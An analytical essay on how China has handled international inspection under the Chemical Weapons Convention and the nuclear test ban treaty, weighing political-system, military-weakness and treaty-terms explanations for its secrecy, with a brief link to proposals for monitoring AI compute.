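# China's record with international inspection under the Chemical Weapons Convention and the nuclear test ban treaty

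## What the two treaties require and how they inspect

The Chemical Weapons Convention (CWC), in force since 1997, bans chemical weapons and provides for inspection of the chemical industry. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty (CTBT) of 1996 bans nuclear explosions and provides for a worldwide network of sensor stations to detect them, some of them in China. Both treaties rely on intrusive verification, meaning compliance checks that put foreign inspectors, instruments or data links on a state's territory.

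China's conduct under the two treaties has differed a great deal. Its chemical industry is among the most heavily inspected in the world. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, in *The Chemical Weapons Convention* (2025), counted 710 inspections by March 2025, while India's National Authority for the Chemical Weapons Convention had counted 383 in Indian plants by June 2024. But for years China's test ban monitoring stations sent no data to the treaty's data centre in Vienna. The first station was certified about two decades after China signed the treaty, and the data stopped again in 2018–2019.

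The contrast is also relevant to proposals for compute monitoring, which would check who holds advanced AI chips, where the chips are and what their owners use them for. Such monitoring would need China's consent, and China's conduct under existing inspection regimes is some evidence of whether it would agree.

### The chemical weapons treaty: from declaration to report

China ratified the Chemical Weapons Convention (CWC) on 25 April 1997, four days before it entered into force, and 193 states had joined by July 2025. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) in The Hague carries out the inspections. The detailed rules are in the CWC's *Annex on Implementation and Verification*. The US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site's *Article-by-Article Analysis of the Convention* notes that this annex has the same legal force as the main articles.

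Nearly all OPCW work in industry consists of routine inspections. These are visits to sites the state itself has declared, and they imply no accusation.

The cycle begins with the national declaration. A new member has 30 days to list its relevant plants, and it updates the list every year. In China an office in the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology coordinates the work, with provincial and sometimes county agencies below it. What a plant must declare depends on what it makes. The treaty sorts the most sensitive substances, the scheduled chemicals, into three schedules by the risk they pose and the extent of their civilian use:

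- Schedule 1 covers chemicals that states have developed or used as weapons and that have little or no peaceful use, such as the nerve agent sarin. The OPCW's *Annex on Chemicals* also allows for the listing of close chemical relatives and of precursors that are a single production step away from a weapon.
- Schedule 2 covers toxic chemicals and precursors with limited commercial use.
- Schedule 3 covers chemicals with a history as weapons, or as ingredients of weapons, that industry nevertheless uses in bulk. Phosgene is an example.

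A fourth category, "other chemical production facilities" (OCPFs), consists of plants that make more than a set quantity of organic chemicals not listed in the treaty's schedules. Their products may be harmless, but the treaty covers these plants because many could make other chemicals with the same equipment. The rules are tighter for plants whose products contain phosphorus, sulphur or fluorine.

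Inspection terms vary by category. The UK government's *Your company and the Chemical Weapons Convention* (2016), a guide for British plant managers, sets them out as follows.

| Category | Sites open to inspection | Minimum notice | Longest inspection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schedule 1 | Any declared production facility | 24 hours before arrival in the country | No limit |
| Schedule 2 | Sites that make, process or consume more than 10 kg, 1 tonne or 10 tonnes, depending on the chemical | 48 hours before arrival at the site | 96 hours |
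| Schedule 3 | Sites that make more than 200 tonnes a year | 120 hours before arrival at the site | 24 hours |
| OCPF | Sites that make more than 200 tonnes a year | 120 hours before arrival at the site | 24 hours |

Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, plants must be declared at output levels well below those that trigger routine inspection. A Schedule 3 plant must be declared once it makes 30 tonnes a year, so a site making 150 tonnes is declared to the OPCW but not routinely inspected. For Schedule 2, the inspection threshold is always ten times the declaration threshold. A Schedule 2 site must also report exact quantities, production capacity and the purpose of each chemical, while an OCPF reports only its main activities and a broad production range, such as "1,000 to 10,000 tonnes".

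The OPCW's staff, the Technical Secretariat, selects sites to inspect from these declarations. Every Schedule 2 site above the inspection threshold receives an initial visit, normally within a year of its first declaration. Later visits depend on risk, which includes how toxic the chemicals are, how much the site stores, and how easily it could convert its equipment. Inspectors have visited British Schedule 2 sites every three to four years on average. The Secretariat chooses Schedule 3 sites and OCPFs using software that picks at random, weighted by geographical spread and each site's characteristics.

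The random draw has an annual ceiling for each country. According to the Chemical Weapons Convention, the combined number of Schedule 3 and OCPF inspections may not exceed three plus 5 per cent of the sites declared in those two categories, or 20, whichever is lower. With *n* declared sites the limit is therefore

min(3 + 0.05*n*, 20).

A country with 100 such sites can receive at most eight inspections a year. The limit reaches 20 at 340 sites and does not rise further, even for a country with several thousand. Inspections of Schedule 1 and Schedule 2 sites do not count toward this limit. The OPCW (2015) put the worldwide total at 241 industry inspections a year, spread over more than 80 states with inspectable plants.

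Members cannot refuse a routine inspection, according to the UK government's guide. They also do not choose the sites. A high national count of inspections is therefore mainly evidence of a large declared industry. It also shows that the government let the inspectors in each time, an obligation that a state could in practice have evaded or obstructed.

A government can reject individual inspectors when the OPCW proposes them, or withdraw its acceptance later, which takes effect after 30 days. It cannot remove an inspector from a team after the OPCW has announced the inspection, and it must acknowledge the notice within one hour. The team, usually two to four people, enters through a designated airport or other point of entry, and the host must get them to the site within 12 hours.

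Plant managers give a briefing of no more than three hours. The inspectors then walk through the production units and may ask to see control rooms, laboratories, warehouses, waste treatment and the first aid room. Afterwards they use the plant's records to try to draw up a material balance, which checks whether the quantities of a chemical that the plant received or produced match what it consumed, sold, discarded and still holds. A gap could mean sloppy bookkeeping or that someone has diverted material. Inspectors do not run the equipment themselves. They may also ask for samples, which plant staff normally take while the inspectors watch.

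Inspectors have weaker rights at the lower-risk sites. At a Schedule 2 plant, the host must provide records as appropriate to show that no one has diverted the chemical. At a Schedule 3 plant or an OCPF, the team sees records only if both sides agree that this would help, and it needs the host's consent to send a sample to an outside laboratory.

The treaty's managed access rules let the inspected state protect unrelated commercial and military secrets while inspectors settle the question before them. Staff may remove papers, cover machines, log off computers, or let the inspectors pick a few rooms at random instead of seeing them all. The state must still show that anything it covers has no forbidden purpose. The UK government advises companies to use these measures sparingly, because routine use would make inspectors suspicious and lead to more questions.

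Within 24 hours of finishing an inspection, the team hands over its preliminary findings, and the host's representative countersigns to acknowledge the contents. The Chemical Weapons Convention gives inspectors ten days to write a final report. The inspected state can attach comments before the report goes to the OPCW's Director-General.

Small errors, such as a wrong address or an outdated product code, are common. An "issue requiring further attention" is more serious and may concern a plant or chemical missing from the declaration. The most serious marking is "uncertainty", for cases where inspectors could not account for all the material or could not see enough to rule out Schedule 1 production. If the Director-General cannot resolve an uncertainty with the government concerned, the matter goes to the Executive Council, the OPCW's governing committee of member states.

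The final reports are confidential. Outsiders can usually find out how many inspections a country has had, but they can learn much less about what the inspectors saw in any one plant.

### Challenge inspection

Routine inspections cover only declared sites, and a government making chemical weapons in secret would be unlikely to declare the factory. The treaty therefore also allows a state that suspects a violation to request a challenge inspection of any site, declared or not. Unless the Executive Council votes to block the request, the inspected state has no right to refuse the inspectors.

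The host gets only 12 hours' notice before the inspection team lands. The state that requested the inspection has drawn a perimeter around the suspected site. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, the host may propose a different perimeter, but it must enclose the whole of the original. The host has up to 36 hours from the team's arrival in the country to bring the inspectors to the perimeter, and the two sides then have up to 72 hours to agree on the final boundary. The host must therefore grant access inside the perimeter within 108 hours of the team's arrival.

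A host could remove evidence in four and a half days, so the rules also cover traffic leaving the site. Within 12 hours of the team's arrival, the host must start recording every vehicle that leaves. Once the inspectors reach the perimeter, they keep their own logs, film the traffic and may check departing vehicles under managed access. They may not search people or private cars. Once inside, they have up to 84 hours to inspect the site.

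How much inspectors would see during a challenge inspection is uncertain. The host must allow "the greatest degree of access", but it may also take measures necessary to protect national security. If it withholds something, it must make every reasonable effort to resolve the suspicion another way, and it may not use the security clause to conceal a violation. Access would therefore depend on negotiation on site. The UK government notes that no state has ever requested or received a challenge inspection, though Britain and some others have held practice exercises.

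### The test ban treaty: from station to data centre

Negotiators in Geneva worked on the CTBT from January 1994 to August 1996. China took part throughout and signed directly after the United States, according to China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs in *China's Signature on Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty*. Until the treaty takes effect, a preparatory organisation in Vienna, the CTBTO, builds and runs the monitoring system.

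The core of the test ban treaty's verification system is the International Monitoring System (IMS), a planned network of 337 stations and laboratories that uses four types of sensor. Seismic stations record vibrations in the ground and are the main means of detecting an underground explosion. Hydroacoustic stations detect sound waves in the oceans, and infrasound stations detect sound in the atmosphere too low for people to hear. Radionuclide stations sample the air for radioactive particles, and some also for radioactive gases. The first three types can locate an explosion but may leave doubt about whether it was nuclear. Radioactive traces can confirm that it was, though they may take days to drift to a detector.

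Stations send their readings to the International Data Centre (IDC) in Vienna, either directly or through a communications node or a national data centre in the host country. Primary seismic stations transmit continuously, while auxiliary ones send data when the IDC asks for them. Recipients can use agreed authentication procedures to check that the data are genuine. The IDC processes and stores the readings and sends the raw data and its analyses to member states.

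The Federation of American Scientists' *Article IV*, a commentary on the test ban treaty's verification clauses, states that the Secretariat in Vienna may not give conclusions about a member's compliance with its basic obligations. Governments have to draw those conclusions themselves.

The host state owns and operates the monitoring stations on its soil, although the Secretariat has authority over the system as a whole. OPCW inspectors are foreigners who visit temporarily, whereas a monitoring station is a permanent installation with local staff. This difference matters a great deal for China's record because the host can physically interrupt a station's link to Vienna whenever it wants.

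A new station must be certified before it counts as part of the working network. The CTBTO and the host first agree on terms of cooperation, survey the site, and install the instruments and the communications link. The station then sends test data to Vienna, and technicians check its performance against the requirements for equipment, reliability and authentication. Certification is the CTBTO's formal acceptance that the station meets its technical requirements. If the host withholds the test data, the CTBTO has no basis for certifying the station, even if it is fully built and its equipment is good.

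Under the treaty's terms, cost is a weak explanation for delay, because the organisation pays for operation and data transmission at most stations, and for construction unless the host prefers to cover it. Hosts of auxiliary seismic stations bear most of the running costs, but the organisation still pays for transmission and authentication.

The treaty also provides for governments to consult each other about suspicious events and to voluntarily report large chemical explosions. These explosions, such as mining blasts, can look like small nuclear tests on a seismograph. If doubts persist, a member can ask for an on-site inspection, which is a search of an area for signs of a nuclear explosion. The treaty's Executive Council, which is separate from the OPCW's, would decide whether to approve the request.

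Such a request may draw on IMS data, national technical means, or both. National technical means are a state's own satellites, sensors and similar tools for monitoring other states. According to the American commentary, some governments feared during the negotiations that countries with better satellites would use them in a discriminatory way, and wanted to exclude such information as grounds for an inspection. The United States insisted on allowing it and prevailed, while the objectors obtained a clause about respect for the sovereignty of states. The United States holds that the clause adds no constraint beyond existing international law.

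### What binds China and what does not

China accepted the CWC's obligations in 1997. It must submit declarations and accept routine inspections, and it would also have to accept a challenge inspection. If it turned a team away without a ground in the treaty, it would breach those obligations.

The CTBT is not in force. It takes effect 180 days after all 44 states listed in an annex have ratified it, and China and the United States are among those that have signed but not ratified. Until then, no one can demand an on-site inspection, and the treaty's duty to supply data does not apply. Signatories that send data to Vienna now do so by agreement with the CTBTO. If China switched off a station today, it would not violate the treaty's verification rules, though it might be breaking an arrangement with the CTBTO.

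Comparing the two records directly can therefore mislead. China accepted hundreds of inspections under a binding treaty, while the years of missing data fell under a voluntary arrangement, so the records are different kinds of evidence about what its government will tolerate. But China chose this legal position, since nothing prevents it from ratifying the CTBT before the United States does.

### Four degrees of intrusion

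The measures in both treaties fall into four groups, according to how far outsiders get into the country.

Declarations are the least intrusive verification measure. The state describes its own activities and no foreigner enters, so on a strict definition they are not intrusive at all. But they do give other governments a list of plants and addresses to check their own intelligence against.

Remote sensors, such as the IMS stations, sit on a country's territory and send data to an international body. Their locations are fixed in advance and the host country runs them, but they may transmit day and night for decades, and the host cannot always know beforehand what they will record.

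During visits to declared sites, such as routine CWC inspections, foreign inspectors come in person for a limited time to places the government itself has listed. The host gets at least a day's notice and can prepare.

Challenge inspections under the CWC and on-site inspections under the CTBT are the most intrusive kind, because a foreign accuser names the site and the host may have declared nothing there. National technical means, such as satellites, are not part of this ranking because they do not need the consent of the country they observe.

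This order is rough, because a sensor that transmits for twenty years may reveal more than a team that spends 24 hours in a paint factory. Still, China has not consistently accepted the milder measures first, though one would expect a government that dislikes foreign inspection to do so. It has admitted inspectors to declared chemical plants hundreds of times, but its remote sensors, which need no foreign team on site, went years without sending data.

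## The view that secrecy follows from the political system or from military weakness

Two common explanations attribute China's attitude to inspection to its secrecy. One holds that a one-party state guards information because controlling it keeps the party in power. The other holds that China hides its forces because it is weaker than the United States, and inspection would show the United States what to target. Other writers put less weight on secrecy and argue that Beijing judges each inspection by the treaty's terms and the effect on China's reputation.

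If China's secrecy comes from its political system, better inspection rules will achieve little while the Communist Party governs as it does now. If it comes from military weakness, China is likely to become more open as its forces grow, and until then to tolerate inspections that stay well away from those forces.

### Secrecy as an instrument of rule

The Communist Party faces no competitive elections, and it controls the press, the courts and the legislature. It can therefore decide what the public learns about an industrial accident, a corrupt general or a failed weapon. Foreign inspectors weaken that control because they write their own account. They may also notice other things, even when the subject of the inspection is harmless.

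*Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman 2019) uses two imaginary countries to illustrate why the same inspection is riskier for a closed state than for an open one. In the open state, a free press reports on public affairs and civilian firms own the sites to be inspected, so inspectors would reveal little that outsiders do not already know. In the closed state, the government controls the press, and the military owns the sites and helps to keep order at home. Inspectors there might learn about the state of the economy, the extent of corruption, or divisions within the army.

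The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, applies the argument to China. "Every government has its secrets, but some need them more than others," CNAS (2022) wrote, calling this a fundamental difference between democracies such as the United States and autocracies such as Russia and China. It added that the growth of open-source data collection forces autocracies to spend heavily on hiding what they do.

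Much of the best evidence that secrecy follows from the political system comes from the Soviet Union, because most of its archives have since opened. Harrison, a historian of the Soviet economy, describes the Soviet Union as one of the most secretive states that ever existed. He defines government secrecy as the capacity to make decisions in secret and conceal their outcomes, and argues it "was fundamental to the reality of the Soviet state". China's Communist Party borrowed much of its organisation from the Soviet party, so the comparison is reasonable, but it does not show how Beijing decides whether to admit inspectors.

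The political-system view also holds that in a country with independent institutions, a journalist, a lawsuit or a parliamentary inquiry may expose a secret treaty violation, which gives other governments some assurance without sending inspectors. China has no such institutions, so foreign governments have to rely more on inspectors and will ask for more access than they would ask of a democracy. The Party also has more to lose by granting that access. Coe and Vaynman similarly expect open societies to find arms control easier with each other than with closed ones.

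The Party also withholds information from its own officials. Tong Zhao, a specialist on Chinese nuclear policy at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, has noted that many top Chinese officials and experts know little about the government's nuclear strategy, according to Semafor's *China's nuclear thinking has shifted*. This would be an inefficient way to confuse American military planners if that were the only purpose of secrecy. But every government restricts military secrets to limit leaks, so Zhao's observation is at most suggestive.

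### Secrecy as the defence of the weaker side

Wu Riqiang, a professor of international relations at Tsinghua University in Beijing, gives a detailed Chinese version of the weakness view in *Why Isn't China Interested in Nuclear Risk Reduction?* (2025). Wu argues that Western arms control theory grew out of the Cold War, when two superpowers each feared a surprise attack by the other, whereas China was "the weaker party in an asymmetric nuclear relationship". It faced American nuclear threats in the Korean War and the Taiwan Strait crises of the 1950s, and a Soviet threat during the border crisis of 1969.

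Early arms control did not reassure Chinese leaders. In 1963 Britain, the Soviet Union and the United States tried to bring China into the Limited Test Ban Treaty, before China had tested a weapon. China had carried out 45 tests when it signed the CTBT in 1996, compared with 1,050 by the United States. In *Keeping Pace with the Times*, Wu (2025) argues that the treaty locked China's weapons programme at a low technical level. He writes that, from Beijing's perspective, the superpowers have often used arms control to hold China back. He describes the resulting tradition of protecting military modernisation, putting new capabilities ahead of reassuring others, and keeping a high level of secrecy.

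The American specialists Gill and Medeiros had noticed the same habit much earlier. In *Foreign and Domestic Influences on China's Arms Control and Nonproliferation Policies*, they wrote in 2000 that the People's Liberation Army (PLA) had long hidden its capabilities as a form of deterrence. An enemy that does not know what it faces has to be careful. They added that China's military leaders were reluctant to share information because it might reveal the PLA's strengths and weaknesses.

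China's nuclear doctrine strengthens the argument. China promises never to use nuclear weapons first, so enough of its missiles must survive an enemy's first strike for it to retaliate, and hiding them is a cheap way to protect them. Rust (2025), an analyst at the Union of Concerned Scientists, therefore warns in *How Should We Read China's First White Paper on Arms Control* that more openness would not necessarily be good news. If China gave up its long-held secrecy, Rust suggests, it might be moving away from a defensive posture.

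China's leaders may not have feared a first strike very much, in which case fear of being targeted would explain less of the secrecy. Lewis (2004), in *The Minimum Means of Reprisal*, counted only about 80 operational Chinese warheads, all for land-based missiles and kept in storage. China could have afforded more. Lewis inferred that its leaders thought a few warheads were enough to deter an attack, and that they worried less about a surprise strike than about losing control of weapons on alert. But the leaders may have felt safe partly because nobody knew where the missiles were. Lewis also expected American plans for preventive strikes to undermine their confidence.

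Secrecy also has limits as a means of deterrence. Oliker, Staerk and colleagues point out that a state has to convince its adversaries that it can respond with devastating force, which requires some transparency about its weapons. This is compatible with the view that secrecy follows from military weakness, since a weaker power should display its missiles but hide their locations. China displayed new DF-61 intercontinental missiles at a parade in Beijing in September 2025.

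### The trade-off between transparency and security

Coe and Vaynman build a general theory of arms control on the same concern. They ask why states so rarely agree to limit weapons when an arms race is expensive for everyone. In their view, the main obstacle is that letting inspectors go anywhere would reveal much more than whether a state is complying. Fear of secret cheating cannot be the whole explanation, because a state could prove its honesty by allowing such access.

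In their model, one state may arm and another monitors it. Monitoring must be good enough to make cheating unattractive, which they call the transparency requirement. In slightly simplified notation, it is

δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ δλG − k.

λ is the chance that a secret arms effort succeeds in a given period, after which everyone can see the new weapons. τ is the chance that monitors detect an effort that has not yet succeeded. S is the value the deal creates, which the cheater would forfeit, and G is the gain from arming successfully compared with being punished. k is the cost of arming, and δ is the discount factor, which is below one. The left side is the expected penalty for cheating, and the right side is the expected profit. If cheating becomes more profitable, τ has to rise.

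The security requirement sets an upper limit on τ. Access can improve the monitoring state's prospects in a war or an arms race, and with enough access that state would gain more by exploiting what it has learned than by keeping the deal. An agreement is possible only if the lowest level of monitoring that deters cheating is still safe for the inspected state. If access gave no military advantage, the two states in the model would always reach a deal, however strong the temptation to cheat.

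The danger depends on what other secrets are at the site, which Coe and Vaynman call "colocated" secrets. A reactor in a civilian complex has few of them, while a missile base has many.

An international inspectorate can reduce the problem by reporting only whether a state is complying. The OPCW does roughly this by keeping its inspection reports confidential. But the inspected state has to trust that no rival intelligence service has people on the team. Coe and Vaynman cite reports that the United States penetrated UNSCOM, the UN commission that inspected Iraq in the 1990s.

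### An example with fifty missiles

Suppose a country has 50 missiles, the low end of the Pentagon's 2013 estimate of 50 to 75 Chinese intercontinental missiles (Klotz 2013). The other numbers here are invented. The country secretly moves its missiles among 500 shelters, with no more than one in each. A rival has 100 warheads for a surprise attack, and each has a 90 per cent chance of destroying a missile in the shelter it hits.

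Without inspections, the rival has to choose 100 shelters at random. On average these contain 10 missiles, and it destroys nine of them, so 41 survive to retaliate.

Now suppose the two countries agree to ban a new type of missile, and the rival wants to know whether one is hidden in the shelters. Inspectors who open a share *f* of the shelters will find it with probability *f*. They will also see the positions of 50*f* permitted missiles. If the rival attacks before these can move, it fires one warhead at each missile it has located. It uses the rest either for second shots or on unopened shelters, and either way each extra warhead destroys 0.09 missiles on average. The number of survivors is

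50 − 0.9(50*f*) − 0.09(100 − 50*f*) = 41 − 40.5*f*.

| Share of shelters inspected | Chance of finding one banned missile | Permitted missiles surviving an attack |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 41 |
| 20% | 20% | 33 |
| 50% | 50% | 21 |
| 80% | 80% | 9 |
| All | 100% | Fewer than 1 |

If the rival insists on a 70 per cent chance of catching a violation, inspectors must open at least 70 per cent of the shelters. But if the inspected government thinks it needs 25 surviving missiles to deter an attack, it cannot let them open more than 39 per cent. No level of inspection satisfies both governments, even if neither plans to cheat or attack. If 10 surviving missiles were enough, any level between 70 and 76 per cent would satisfy both. Missile defence makes agreement even harder, because a government that expects the rival to intercept 10 missiles needs 10 more to survive.

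The same attack would be much less dangerous to a country with 400 missiles, which could publish every location, lose 90 missiles and still have 310. This helps to explain why American officials tend to see less conflict between transparency and security. According to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, Ellen Tauscher, then the US under secretary of state for arms control, argued that American disclosures proved "that transparency and security can go together".

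### What earlier negotiations suggest

Britain between the world wars had a free press and an elected parliament, yet it opposed international inspection of its armaments. Coe and Vaynman quote a 1932 Admiralty assessment that some stocks of war material had fallen dangerously low, which was acceptable only as long as other countries did not know. This fits the view that secrecy follows from military weakness, and it shows that a democracy can be secretive too.

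The Soviet Union was a one-party state, but it accepted on-site inspection under the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987, which eliminated the two superpowers' land-based intermediate-range missiles. By then it roughly matched the United States in nuclear strength. American negotiators had also dropped their demand for inspections "anytime anywhere" and instead proposed access to a single production facility, where a sensor would detect any banned missile leaving the site without revealing the design of other missiles.

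The Soviet case only partly supports the weakness view. Moscow was already a nuclear equal when it rejected inspections in the first round of talks (1980 to 1983). According to Coe and Vaynman, Soviet political leaders changed their minds largely because they concluded the military was using secrecy to hide waste and incompetence. This explanation is close to the political-system view, in which officials hide their own failings. The change also came as Mikhail Gorbachev was loosening state control of information in general.

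Iraq in the 1990s fits both explanations. It had suspended its programmes for weapons of mass destruction by 1996 but continued to obstruct inspectors. Nearly all the obstruction was at sensitive sites such as Saddam Hussein's palaces and the offices of the service that guarded him. In captured recordings, he and senior officials discussed the risk that inspections posed to the regime's internal security. The United States was supporting attempts to overthrow him, so he had reason to fear both his opponents at home and a much stronger foreign power. Senior American officials took the obstruction as evidence of hidden weapons. Analysts could make the same mistake about China if they infer its motives from a refusal alone.

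### Beijing's doctrine of voluntary transparency

The Chinese government explains its nuclear secrecy by appealing to each state's right to decide what to disclose. *China's Arms Control, Disarmament, and Nonproliferation in the New Era*, a white paper published by the State Council Information Office in November 2025, states that nuclear transparency should build mutual trust and take account of each country's security, and that states should practise it voluntarily, according to their own conditions. It adds that in the present international situation "transparency in intentions and policies is of the most practical significance". The government regards its pledge not to use nuclear weapons first as the leading example of such transparency.

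The State Council Information Office cites China's published policy papers, its six national reports on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and its advance notice of some missile launches as evidence of openness. One of those launches sent an intercontinental missile into the Pacific in September 2024. None of these measures lets foreigners check anything in China. Rust concludes that Beijing does not accept that it should disclose more about the capabilities and locations of its weapons.

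Inspectors cannot verify intentions, but there is a reasonable argument for putting intentions first. The number of warheads a country has does not show what it plans to do with them, and a small nuclear power can explain its policy without revealing where its weapons are. *Continuity and Change in China's Nuclear Posture* (2026), an American assessment, finds that China still appears to follow its no-first-use policy, but judges that Chinese leaders would probably consider dropping it if they faced a threat to the country's existence. In Coe and Vaynman's model, a declared intention does not raise τ.

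The doctrine is compatible with both explanations. Voluntary disclosure lets the Party control what is released, and the reference to each country's security fits the position of a weaker power. Gill and Medeiros quote similar language from 1996, when Sha Zukang, then China's disarmament ambassador, opposed any military transparency "that disregards a nation's real condition".

The doctrine of voluntary transparency concerns nuclear weapons and is not a general Chinese rule about inspection. Under the CWC, China has accepted chemical inspections that it has no right to refuse.

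### What each view predicts for the two treaties

The mechanisms behind the two views lead to fairly definite expectations about China's conduct.

| Area | If the political system explains secrecy | If military weakness explains secrecy |
|---|---|---|
| Chemical plants | Reluctance, or access on condition that the Chinese public learns nothing | Ready access, except at plants that also serve the military |
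| Military chemical sites | Resistance, even at disused sites | Resistance at active bases, but access to disused sites |
| Monitoring station data | Reluctance about all data that leave state control | Little concern, except about data that could reveal China's own tests |
| Nuclear test site | Resistance | Resistance |
| A stronger China | No more openness without political change | More openness once leaders trust their forces to survive an attack |

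The predictions differ most clearly for the chemical industry. An ordinary chemical plant has no missiles to find, so a government worried about targeting has little reason to keep inspectors out. Some friction is still likely, since a civilian plant may have military customers and, as Vaynman and Volpe (2023) observe in *Dual Use Deception*, almost all technology is dual use to some degree. A party that needs to control information in general has more to worry about, because even a fertiliser plant may hold records of a toxic spill or a bribe.

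The political-system view can be adjusted to explain why China accepts chemical inspections. OPCW reports are confidential, so the Party might admit inspectors without any risk that Chinese citizens would read their findings. This is plausible, but it makes the view harder to test, because both access and refusal would be consistent with it. The adjusted view still implies that Beijing cares a great deal about who reads the results, whereas if weakness is the reason, Beijing should care more about who the inspectors are and whether any of them might pass information to the American military.

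Secrecy about active military bases does little to show which view is right, because the bases contain both secrets useful to an enemy and evidence of corruption or poor discipline that would embarrass the Party. Disused sites are more informative. An abandoned weapons store matters little to an enemy choosing targets, so persistent refusal to open one would support the political-system view.

Monitoring stations are a less obvious case. Vaynman argues in *Better Monitoring and Better Spying* (2021) that information gathered to check an agreement can also give another state a military advantage. This risk is small for a seismic station, which cannot show where a mobile missile is parked, but its data could help outsiders estimate the size of an underground explosion at a test site. If military weakness explains the secrecy, China should be most protective of the stations and sensors best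 placed to detect its own tests. If the Party objects to losing control of information as such, the type and location of the sensor should matter less, and interruptions in the data might coincide with sensitive political moments at home.

Both views predict that China would resist a search of its nuclear test site. The search might reveal how far China's warhead designs have advanced, which matters to a country that conducted so few tests. It would also follow a public accusation by a foreign government, which the Party would have to explain or conceal. Analysts could therefore learn almost nothing from China's resistance about which view is right.

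### What should happen as China grows stronger

If military weakness fully explained China's secrecy, China should become somewhat more open as its nuclear arsenal grows. Wu gives estimates of about 260 warheads in 2015 and 600 in 2025, and the Arms Control Association's *China Signals Continuity in Nuclear Policy Paper* (2025) cites an American intelligence forecast of roughly 1,000 by 2030.

So far there has been little sign that China is becoming more open as its military grows stronger. *China on Arms Control, Nonproliferation, and Strategic Stability* (2019) noted that China remained reluctant to join American and Russian missile agreements even as it narrowed the gap in capabilities, and that it had resisted some American requests for more transparency. The Wire China's *Why China's Nuclear Ambitions are Worrying the World* also describes rapid nuclear expansion by a country that resists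 committing to transparency.

Wu replies that the number of warheads is the wrong measure. He writes that Chinese strategists are unlikely to see a shared interest in reducing nuclear risks "unless they first believe that China's nuclear forces can endure a first strike". They still doubt this because the United States keeps improving its missile defences and its ability to destroy missiles before launch. In the 50-missile example, the equivalent would be a rival that gains more warheads and better interceptors as the defender's force grows.

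This is a fair reply, but one could repeat it indefinitely, because the United States will go on improving its weapons and Beijing will always have some reason to feel insecure. The weakness view is testable only if some outward sign would show that China's leaders have come to trust their forces. One such sign might be a willingness to discuss measures they used to reject, such as regular launch notifications or data exchanges.

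A few Chinese scholars are arguing for a change. Wu thinks Beijing should put more emphasis on risk reduction as its arsenal grows. Jiang (2026), of Fudan University in Shanghai, proposes that the United States, Russia and China hold bilateral talks to increase nuclear transparency. Rust sees a possible hint in the 2025 white paper that Beijing has become more open to voluntary measures. But the government has not adopted a new policy on inspection.

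If China does start to share more, launch notices and policy talks would be weak evidence against the view that its secrecy follows from its political system, since the Party would still choose every fact it released. Giving foreign inspectors access to a Chinese missile site and the right to report what they found would be much stronger evidence against that view.

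## The view that Beijing judges each inspection by its terms

China's response to inspection varies from one treaty to the next, even though its political system and military position do not. A third explanation, based on this variation, is that Beijing weighs the benefits and drawbacks of each proposal and accepts inspection when the terms suit it, whatever China's form of government or military strength.

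The UN Register of Conventional Arms, to which governments report their yearly trade in major weapons, is a small example. According to Gill and Medeiros, China reported every year after the register began, then withheld its figures for 1997 and 1998. Its official reason was that the United States had listed arms exports to Taiwan, which Beijing does not recognise as a state. Communist Party rule and the PLA's weakness relative to American forces had not changed, so neither explains the decision. However, the register involves no inspectors, and even when China reported, it omitted some transfers that other countries declared.

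Chinese diplomats and foreign specialists have pointed to several terms that seem to matter to Beijing. Each term needs separate treatment, since China may care about one and not another.

### Equal rules for every member

When a treaty gives all members the same duties, an inspection in China does not single China out. International staff choose the site, and American plants are subject to the same visits. If Chinese leaders agree to a demand that Washington makes alone, they appear to be giving in to a rival.

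Gill and Medeiros compared multilateral and American pressure on China in the 1990s. Many governments urged China to sign the CTBT and publish more about its forces, whereas the demand to stop selling military technology to Iran came almost entirely from the United States. American pressure irritated Beijing and provoked "outright recalcitrance", and China went along grudgingly at best. In *Rebuilding Bilateral Consensus*, Medeiros (2001) adds that Chinese officials thought American diplomats were disingenuous in presenting their own worries about Iran as a global concern.

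American pressure did work in some cases. In 1997 China promised Washington that it would start no new nuclear cooperation with Iran, which went further than any treaty required. But the promise covered exports and gave foreigners no access to Chinese sites. The evidence therefore fits the narrower claim that Beijing will bargain with a single power over trade but prefers common rules for admitting foreign inspectors.

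Beijing has also accepted unequal rules that favour it. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) lets five states, including China, keep nuclear weapons and forbids them to everyone else. Sha Zukang, who negotiated the CTBT for China, recalled in the Wilson Center's *Oral History Interview with Sha Zukang* (2016) that many people considered the NPT discriminatory. China still joined it in 1992.

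### A part in writing the rules

Sha said China had initially kept its distance from arms control partly because it was absent when other governments wrote the treaties. They had concluded the NPT before the People's Republic took China's seat at the United Nations in 1971. He described the attitude of the time as "Why should we join?"

A government that helps draft a treaty can remove dangerous clauses before they bind anyone. Its negotiators can also defend the text at home afterwards because they know what each clause permits. Gill and Medeiros report that Sha was especially active in presenting the Foreign Ministry's case for the CTBT to China's military leaders.

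The history of the CWC fits this condition well. Medeiros notes that China joined the Conference on Disarmament in Geneva in the late 1970s, when chemical weapons were the conference's most active subject. Over the following years, Chinese and American negotiators narrowed their differences, especially on verification. China also bargained over the CTBT's inspection rules but then went years without sending monitoring data, so helping to draft the rules does not guarantee cooperation.

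China does not always need a say in the rules to support inspection. It had no part in founding the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civilian nuclear plants. Sha said that Chinese officials at first saw the agency as a "watchdog" for the interests of developed countries, but that China later supported it fully. In the meantime, the IAEA helped China's new nuclear industry meet technical standards. This practical help may have made up for China's lack of a say in the rules.

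### Declared civilian sites

If inspectors visit only civilian sites on the government's own list, officials can judge beforehand what a visit might reveal and keep sensitive military work elsewhere.

China cooperated with this kind of inspection from the start. By about 2000, according to Medeiros, it had submitted its initial and annual declarations under the CWC and allowed more than a dozen inspections. It had also helped the OPCW run two training courses for inspectors, in 1997 and 1998. A vice-premier headed the Chinese office responsible for the treaty, which gave local officials and plant managers a strong reason to comply.

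But the CWC also allows challenge inspections of undeclared and military sites, and China ratified it anyway. A preference for inspections of declared civilian sites therefore cannot fully explain why China joined. Beijing may have expected that no one would request a challenge inspection, or that managed access would protect its secrets if someone did.

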